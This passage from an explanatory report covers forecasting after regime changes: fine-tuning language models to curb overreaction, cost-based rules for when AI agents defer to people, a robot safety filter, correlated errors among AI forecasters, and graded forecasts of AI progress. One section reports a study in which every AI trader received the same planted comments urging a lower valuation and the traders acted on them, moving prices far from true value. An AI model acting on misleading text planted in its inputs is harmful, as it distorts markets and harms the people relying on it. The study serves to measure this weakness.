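where $\rho$ is the persistence and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If $\rho$ is 0, a high value says nothing about the next one. If it is 1, the whole of a change carries over.

The model received 40 past values, then made forecasts one and two periods ahead over 40 rounds, so it forecast most values twice. Gao and colleagues regressed the final error (the outcome minus the latest forecast) on the latest revision. A slope of −0.4 means that after an upward revision of 1 point, the outcome tends to fall 0.4 points further below the forecast, so the model has overreacted.

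Before fine-tuning, the slope ranged from −0.46 when $\rho$ was 0 to −0.26 when it was 1. People in the original version of the experiment also overreacted most to the least persistent series. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a history with the statistically correct forecast. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars. On new series, the fine-tuned model's slopes were between −0.07 and −0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

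This slope is an imperfect measure of overreaction because random variation in a model's answers also makes it negative. When $\rho$ is 0, the correct forecast is constant. If a model's two forecasts of each value varied around that constant independently and by the same amount, the slope would be −0.5 even though the model was not reacting to anything. The initial −0.46 may therefore partly reflect noisy answers.

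A second test avoids this problem by measuring the response to past data directly. Gao and colleagues gave the model twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. If the latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the original model's forecast was 3.9 points higher. After fine-tuning, the forecast was 1.2 points lower, reflecting a tendency for recent winners to fall back. The fine-tuning data ended in 2011, but the correction still held in the test period, 2016 to 2024.

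Larger models may need less correction on simple series. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the same kind of experiment on models that are now old. Smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, treated the series as more persistent than they were, while larger ones, such as Claude 3 Opus, judged persistence more accurately and came close to the true values. Greater capability also helped in Merrill and colleagues' straight-line control.

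Bini and colleagues also tried telling models to act as rational investors. This reduced biases only modestly across their experiments, and adding more useful information to the instruction didn't work. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompts had almost no effect on forecasts of stock returns. They argue that training has built the bias into the model's parameters, so correcting it requires changing those parameters.

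Fine-tuning replaces one habitual response with another that suits only the kind of process in the training examples. Each artificial series had a constant mean and persistence. A model that learns from such examples to expect a return to the old average could do badly if the average has changed for good. To prepare a model for both possibilities, the training examples would need to include both series that recover and series whose average changes permanently, in roughly the proportions the forecaster expects, which fine-tuning can't supply.

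## When an AI agent should search, defer or hold back

An AI agent may act on its own forecast by placing an order, buying shares or moving a robot arm. If it is unsure of the forecast, it can search for more information, defer to a person or another source, or do nothing. The right choice depends on the downsides of each option, and a regime change can alter that choice even when the forecast stays the same.

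### The deferral rule

Let $r$ be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $D$ the cost of deferring. Acting costs $rL$ on average, so the agent should defer when

$$rL > D, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad r > \frac{D}{L}$$

If a mistake is twenty times as bad as a deferral, the agent should defer whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of $c$, the agent answers "yes" when the probability is above $1-c$, answers "no" when it is below $c$, and defers in between. With $c = 0.2$, forecasts of 88% and 96% both lead to "yes", so the agent needs accurate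 probabilities mainly near its thresholds.

Evaluators can build the same rule into a test's scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow whatever threshold the user states in the prompt, because earlier training methods built in a single attitude to risk.

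### The same forecast before and after a change

Suppose an agent orders parts for a factory and forecasts a 97% chance that a supplier will deliver on time. A late delivery costs £1,000. For £50, the agent can ask a human buyer, who will always prevent the loss. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when the risk of late delivery is above 5%. In the old regime, 3% of deliveries with this forecast were late. At that rate, ordering without asking costs £30 on average, so the agent should go ahead.

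Then the government introduces new border checks. The model again forecasts 97%, but there is now a 20% chance that the checks have changed the relation between its inputs and delivery times. If they have, 20% of deliveries with this forecast will be late. The average risk of a late delivery is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20%, or 6.4%, so going ahead costs £64 on average. The agent should now defer, as it should whenever the chance of such a change is above about 12%.

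Doubt about the forecast matters here because it raises the average risk. If the checks were equally likely to lower the risk to 1% or raise it to 5%, the average would still be 3%, and the agent should still go ahead.

Searching may be better than either going ahead or deferring to the buyer straight away. Suppose the agent can pay £10 to find out for certain whether the checks are delaying this supplier. If they aren't, it goes ahead at an average cost of £30, and if they are, it defers to the buyer at a cost of £50. The average cost is £34, or £44 including the search, which is less than the £50 for deferring straight away. Before the change, the search would have wasted money because no answer could have altered the decision.

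When an agent forecasts a quantity, a wider distribution can change its decision even if the centre stays the same. Suppose an agent pays invoices and expects to have £50,000 left in the account, with a normally distributed error. A standard deviation of £20,000 implies a 0.6% chance of an overdraft. If the standard deviation doubles to £40,000, the chance rises to 10.6%. If an overdraft costs £1,000 and asking costs £50, the agent should pay without asking in the first case and ask before paying in the second.

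### When the reviewer can be wrong

Deferring is less useful if the person makes mistakes too. In the delivery example after the change, deferring costs more than going ahead if the buyer overlooks more than 22% of late deliveries.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, derive a general rule. Let $p$ be the probability of the event, $a$ the reviewer's accuracy and $c_h$ the cost of a review. A missed event costs $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$. If $c_{err}$ is whichever of these two costs applies when the agent's own answer is wrong, the agent should defer when

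$$r\,c_{err} > c_h + (1-a)\big(p\,c_{FN} + (1-p)\,c_{FP}\big)$$

The last term is the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes. The rule assumes the reviewer is equally accurate whether or not the event happens.

Yu and colleagues tested several deferral rules on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. They used illustrative penalties of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, the agent should defer a "not warm" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%.

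The model was right on 93% of the days that one rule sent for review, so a reviewer had to be right more often than that on those days to improve overall accuracy. In simulations, a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tires during a ten-hour shift and recovers after lunch. A regime change could affect accuracy for longer, because the reviewer's experience, like the model's training data, comes from the old regime.

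### The cost of deferring too often

An agent that defers every case makes no mistakes but does no useful work. Evaluators can measure this trade-off by plotting the error rate on the cases an agent handles against the share of cases it handles, known as its coverage. (In earlier sections, coverage meant the share of outcomes inside prediction intervals.)

Suppose an agent ranks 100 cases by risk and would make mistakes on 2% of the safest 50, 10% of the next 30 and 40% of the riskiest 20. Each mistake costs £1,000 and each deferral to a perfect reviewer costs £50. The last two columns show what happens if a regime change makes the ranking useless while the total number of mistakes stays the same.

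| Cases the agent handles | Error rate, useful ranking | Total cost | Error rate, useless ranking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £5,000 | – | £5,000 |
| 50 | 2% | £3,500 | 12% | £8,500 |
| 80 | 5% | £5,000 | 12% | £10,600 |
| All 100 | 12% | £12,000 | 12% | £12,000 |

If the agent's ranking separates safe cases from risky ones, the agent saves money by handling the safest half. When the ranking stops doing this, deferring every case is cheapest until the agent can tell them apart again.

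Real models get worse at ranking cases by difficulty when conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested models on artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the data differed more from the training data, deferring the least confident cases became a less reliable way to leave the model with the easy ones. Rescaling the model's confidence improved calibration but did not fix this.

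In the river study, the simplest rule deferred whenever the model's confidence was low. It sent 31% of days for review and cost 0.42 per day, compared with 1 for reviewing every day. A cruder rule sent 75% of days for review and caught 93% of the model's errors, but cost 1.24. The errors it missed added about as much cost as six missed warm days over the whole test, enough to make it worse than reviewing every day. Adjusting the threshold at which the model predicted a warm day, with no reviews, also cost less than reviewing every day, at 0.60.

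Yu and colleagues then applied the model to ten other river stations, where its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. The confidence rule still deferred on at most 36% of days and never had the lowest cost. A separate check compared each day's inputs with the training data and flagged every day at every station. Deferring every day had the lowest cost at eight stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. Doing so is a sensible temporary response, but the agent needs local data before it can be useful again. The check can also miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because it compares only inputs.

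*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that guarantees under arbitrary shifts require either assumptions about the shift or permission to abstain in some cases. Some agents already hold back on their own. An Anthropic study found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This finding doesn't show whether Claude Code pauses at the right times.

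### When to search and when to trust the market

For a forecasting agent, deferring can mean using the price in a prediction market instead of its own estimate. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) compared the two in *TimeSeek* by asking ten models about 150 yes-or-no markets on the US exchange Kalshi, at five dates between each market's opening and close. At each date, the models answered once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. They could not see the market price, and searches returned only pages published before the forecast date.

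The table shows the skill of four of the models with search. Here the benchmark for skill is the market's Brier score, not the base rate's, so a positive figure means the model beat the market. "Undecided" markets had prices within 10 percentage points of 50%, and "near-certain" ones had prices more than 40 points from 50%.

| Model | Just after opening | Halfway | Just before closing | Undecided markets | Near-certain markets |
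|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17% | −14% | −83% | +30% | −69% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +12% | −31% | −94% | +18% | −113% |
| GPT-5.2 | +9% | −34% | −96% | +22% | −107% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −8% | −37% | −73% | +5% | −83% |

None of the ten models beat the market over all dates combined. Four beat it just after opening, but none did just before closing. Seven beat it on undecided markets.

Part of this pattern comes from how skill is measured. When the market is nearly certain and right, its Brier score is close to zero, so a small absolute difference is a large percentage of that score. If the market scores 0.020 and a model 0.037, the model's skill is −85%. A market at exactly 50% always scores 0.25, so beating it only requires some ability to tell which events are more likely.

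The results suggest that an agent should use Claude's forecast when the market price is within 20 points of 50% and defer to the market price otherwise. In this sample, that rule would have beaten the market overall, with the agent making its own forecast in 31% of cases. But the rule comes from these same results, and nobody has tested it on new markets.

Search improved every model's overall score but worsened scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped all ten models on economics and sports questions but hurt seven of them on politics. Without search, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics, with a skill of −0.5%, but its skill fell to −48% with search.

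Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and 30 markets per subject is a small sample, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also didn't select markets affected by a regime change. A market may be undecided just because the event is hard to predict, so the study can't show whether models or markets adapt faster to a new regime.

Searching can also make a model too willing to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but reduced accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Soon after a regime change, there may be no published answer yet to an important question, such as how long the change will last. An agent that keeps searching could then mistake a large number of articles for strong evidence.

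### A robot that becomes more cautious after errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the adaptive update rule described earlier to decide when a robot should hold back. The robot has a world model, which is learned and predicts what will happen after each action. A safety filter assigns a value to the predicted state and, if the value is too low, replaces the planned action with a safer one. But a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look safe.

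At each step, the method measures the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state the robot then observed. The adaptive rule turns recent distances into a radius $q$, which grows after large errors and shrinks after small ones. The filter then uses the worst safety value within that radius of the next predicted state $\hat{z}$:

$$\bar{V} = \min V(z) \quad\text{for all } z \text{ with } \lVert z-\hat{z}\rVert \le \min(q,\, q_{\max})$$

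The cap $q_{\max}$ stops the filter from considering implausible states, much as a cap on a prediction interval keeps it from becoming unbounded.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The new filter intervened in time, while cars using three existing safety filters hit an obstacle. One of those filters relied on disagreement among several predictive models. It failed because the models' predictions still agreed after they had all become wrong.

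In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the time between steps and delayed the camera images, their method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than two of the existing filters. The filter based on disagreement had even fewer failures, but with it the arm often stalled before finishing the task. Cao and Bansal's method also left more tasks unfinished than it had under normal conditions.

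The researchers then made 480 runs on a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded attempts that had succeeded or failed. When images were delayed, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best existing one.

The method benefits from very fast feedback. In the earlier example, guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target required 340 outcomes. The robot takes 15 steps a second, so it collects that many in 23 seconds.

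Even so, the cap weakens the guarantee. With the settings for the real arm, the theorem guarantees with only 75% probability that, after 340 steps, errors will have exceeded the radius at most half the time. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which a regime change could make false. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts only after errors appear and provides no formal guarantee of safety.

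### Agents that make the same mistakes

An agent can also consult other models and treat their agreement as a reason to act. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. As with missed forecasts in a single year, $N$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ provide only as much evidence as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Going from 5 agents to 40 produced no clear improvement. The correlation between different model families was 0.40, which would make ten agents worth 2.2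 independent ones.

Training models on human preferences seems to be one cause. In a pair of 70-billion-parameter models that differed only in this step, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. But these models are fairly small, and the quiz focuses on common misconceptions, which may make shared mistakes more likely.

Forecasts of real events show similar correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions without letting them search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation overstates how much the models share faults, because some of it is unavoidable. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, since only the outcome determines whether each forecast was too high or too low.

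More recent models also tend to give similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it reduced the combination's accuracy most, because its forecasts were less similar to the other models'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The study has no confidence intervals, so each model's exact contribution is uncertain.

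Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to make them behave differently. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how similar the rest was across models. On this measure, more capable models were more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. With only seven models, though, one or two could account for much of the link with capability.

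Ross and colleagues also simulated markets that combined AI traders with traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the AI traders' share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

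The comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience. It still shows how one misleading source can affect every agent at once. After a regime change, reports based on the old regime could have the same effect, even if nobody meant to mislead.

The evidence from live trading is more extreme but harder to interpret. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models said either "buy" or "sell" about the same stock, all three said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, whereas a majority vote of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the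 time.

The agreement is partly a result of how Zhang selected the calls. Zhang excluded days when any model's call was "hold", and these may be the days when the models disagreed. The accuracy figures come from only 177 sets of calls, many covering overlapping 20-day periods. The optimism didn't always hurt, because most stocks rose over the 20 days after a call, including when the call followed a fall.

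### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time about whether a regime has changed, and the prior probability of a change is 50%. If all three say it has changed and their errors are independent, the probability of a change is $0.8^3/(0.8^3+0.2^3)$, or 98%.

Now suppose that on 70% of occasions the agents all make the same judgement, because they rely on the same training data or news reports, and on the other 30% they judge independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.7. The probability that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.512, or 71.4%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 14.2%. If all three report a change, the chance that one has occurred is therefore 83%, barely more than the 80% from one agent alone. If ten agents agree, the chance falls slightly to 81%, because agreement among ten is a stronger sign that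 they are all repeating a single judgement.

This difference can change whether an agent should defer. An agent that may act only when its risk of error is below 5% could act when three independent agents agree, but not when the three correlated ones do. To set the threshold correctly, the operator needs to know how often unanimous answers have been right, preferably since the change.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proposes giving each agent different documents, so that averaging the agents' forecasts can cancel some of the errors. After a regime change, this will help much less if all the documents describe the old regime.

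## Forecasts of AI progress after the surprises of 2025 and 2026

AI progress is a recent test of these methods because its pace changed after many people had recorded numerical forecasts. The change is easiest to see in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the time horizon's growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

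### What each group expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April.

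Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions. In a 2022 tournament, their median date for an AI system that could pass four demanding tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extended to technical subjects such as AI.

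AI researchers also missed the progress in mathematics. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, over 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A median of 2054 still allows for an early success, with a 4% probability by September 2026 if the chance were the same every year. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027.

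Another survey asked 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI scored their answers. The table adds a forecast from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests coding, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems.

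| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
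| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. But the AI Digest respondents had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025, a year earlier than Todd's 32%, and the result was 40.7%. So it was possible to foresee the progress of 2025. The survey didn't ask about 2026, when the score more than doubled.

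### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the same people as the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual gain was only 2.5 points. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

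The overall figure of 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026.

Progress on real work may also lag well behind progress on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress. Naam argues that the gap is growing.

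AI models are also weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Coding and mathematics are easier to train on because answers can be checked automatically, so a forecaster who was too cautious about FrontierMath may still have been right to be cautious about research judgement.

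### One correction for every measure

After seeing the FrontierMath result, a forecaster might raise every forecast about AI. The AI Digest survey shows how that would have worked in 2025. The third column doubles the odds of each median forecast, which is the same as Platt scaling with an offset of 0.69. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Median forecast | With odds doubled | Outcome |
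|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 77% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 75% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 94% | 81% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 57% | 41% |

The correction improves two forecasts, worsens two, and reduces the average error only from 10.1 to 9.3 percentage points, even though the forecaster in this example knew in advance that most of the forecasts would be too low. The same correction would have raised the forecast for public concern from 2% to almost 4%, when the outcome was 0.6%. It would also have been wrong for GDP and employment, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effects by now.

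Forecast errors have varied by measure before. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared researchers' answers to an older AI Impacts survey with events over the following six years and concluded that, on the whole, the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right".

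General optimism didn't help much either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The survey also contains a small test of overcorrection. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median afterwards was around 10% above it.

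This is weak evidence that anyone overreacted. Different people answered before and after the announcement (138 before and 275 after, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The 25% score for o3 was OpenAI's own figure, whereas Epoch AI's best result for the model was 18.7%. The later forecasters started from a number about a third too high by the standard used to measure the outcome, which could account for the whole overshoot.

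### Halfway between two trends

Todd attributes many of his low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate. His forecasts often lay halfway between the two trends, and progress then stayed on the faster one.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and described progress as only somewhat faster than before. The *AI 2027* forecasters also started from a middle figure, a doubling time of 5.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two of them cut it in April 2026, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and new models stayed on the fast trend.

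METR's figures from November 2026 show what is wrong with a halfway forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The forecast for $t$ months ahead is

$$H(t) = 27 \times 2^{\,t/d}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months. After a year, the horizon is 272 hours if $d$ stays at 3.6, and 89 hours if it returns to the earlier seven months. The geometric mean of the two is about 155 hours, which implies a doubling time of 4.8 months. Neither trend predicts that.

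Suppose 80% of measurements fall within a factor of 1.5 of whichever trend holds, and their logarithms are normally distributed. A forecaster who centres the forecast on 155 hours and allows only for this scatter would give an 80% interval of 103 to 233 hours. That interval excludes the central values of both trends, 89 and 272 hours, and would contain only 31% of outcomes under either trend.

An equal mixture of the two trends has an 80% interval from 68 to 355 hours, which contains about 80% of outcomes whichever trend holds. Its median is also 155 hours. Todd's halfway figures could therefore have been reasonable medians at the time, even though they missed. His clearer mistake was making his intervals for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro too narrow to include the results.

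Widening a single forecast around 155 hours would give almost the same interval, but it would make 155 hours the most likely result. Under the mixture, 155 hours is less than half as likely as 89 or 272 hours on a logarithmic scale. The mixture also keeps the trends separate, so forecasters can reweight them after new measurements.

### What one new measurement changes

The faster trend reaches 86 hours after six months, and the slower one reaches 49. When a new measurement arrives, the forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the weight on each trend, as in change-point detection. The calculations in the table use equal starting weights and the same scatter as before.

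| Measured after six months | Weight on the faster trend | Chance of more than 200 hours at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement yet | 50% | 42% |
| 49 hours | 17% | 15% |
| 65 hours | 51% | 42% |
| 86 hours | 83% | 69% |
| 110 hours | 95% | 79% |

A forecaster learns almost nothing about which trend holds from a result of 65 hours, because it lies midway between the predictions. The result should raise the forecaster's confidence in a middle trend only if they had already given that trend some probability.

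The same calculation suggests how much a forecaster could have known in August 2025. By then, about 230 days into the year, a doubling time of 135 days implied a horizon only 1.5 times as long as a doubling time of 210 days did. Assuming the same scatter, a single measurement exactly on the faster trend would have raised that trend's weight from 50% to 71%. Several models were available to measure, but the measurements would not have been fully independent, because errors in the tasks affect all of them.

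Equal weights are only an illustration, and someone who has followed the measurements through 2026 should probably favour the faster trend. The slower trend still deserves some weight because *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending and can no longer grow so quickly.

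Progress could also speed up again, and Todd says he gave that possibility too little weight. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, the horizon would reach about 750 hours in a year. The two-trend mixture gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a result that high, so it needs a third component.

### When the measuring tool changes

The update assumes that both measurements use the same scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks in the set used until November, none longer than 30 hours, and reports that the choice of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. In November, METR added much longer tasks, so part of any jump could come from the new set rather than the models.

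*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Estimates of the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size wouldn't change the trend if it affected every measurement equally, but if it affected only the later ones, it could easily mislead a forecaster, because the two predictions for six months ahead differ by a factor of only 1.75.

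A small error in the doubling time can change the forecast a lot. If the estimate of 3.6 months is off by 10% in either direction, the forecast for a year ahead could be anywhere from 221 to 352 hours.

### A result with a 4% chance

In November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters had to decide how far to revise their forecasts after a single report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this implies a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI itself. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the forecasters had earlier graded as too fast. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%.

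In the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because two data points rule out some of the fastest growth. After considering several methods, all the authors now expect this milestone in 2027. The most optimistic of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

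Filtering on 1.7 treats the figure as exact, but METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose the true AI-driven speed-up is either 1.7 times, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2 times. If we treat METR's range as an 80% interval for measurement error, an estimate of 1.7 raises the probability that the true speed-up is 1.7 from 4% to only about 7%.

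That calculation assumes the old model's 4% was right, but the model may have been wrong. A forecaster who thinks it was should revise much further. Outsiders can't easily check, since METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

The report also matters more for some forecasts than for others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit that acceleration, even though it hasn't slowed progress so far.

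### Ceilings, shared causes and early verdicts

A benchmark near its maximum can hide fast progress. Epoch AI notes that at least one of the many models it had run had solved 87% of SWE-bench Verified problems, so the median forecast of 88% for a single model left almost no room for a higher score. FrontierMath, at 94%, can now show little further improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so forecast errors of 62 points on one test and 7 on another can't be compared directly.

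The outcomes also share causes. In the 2025 survey, 77% of the 906 valid 80% intervals contained the result, but this is limited evidence of good calibration because the intervals cover only seven questions, and coverage ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together because the same new models set most of the records. The results on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem are likewise closer to one surprise about mathematics than two.

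Whether people seem to overestimate or underestimate AI can depend on which forecasts are scored. Todd's review suggests that they underestimate it, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions, suggests the opposite. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions and judged four of them wrong, including that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code.

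Timing also biases reviews written in autumn 2026, which include many of the end-of-year forecasts that were too low and few of those that were too high. A forecast is known to be too low as soon as the score passes it, which can be months before the deadline, but one that is too high usually stays open until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies is still open, and he says it may prove too optimistic.
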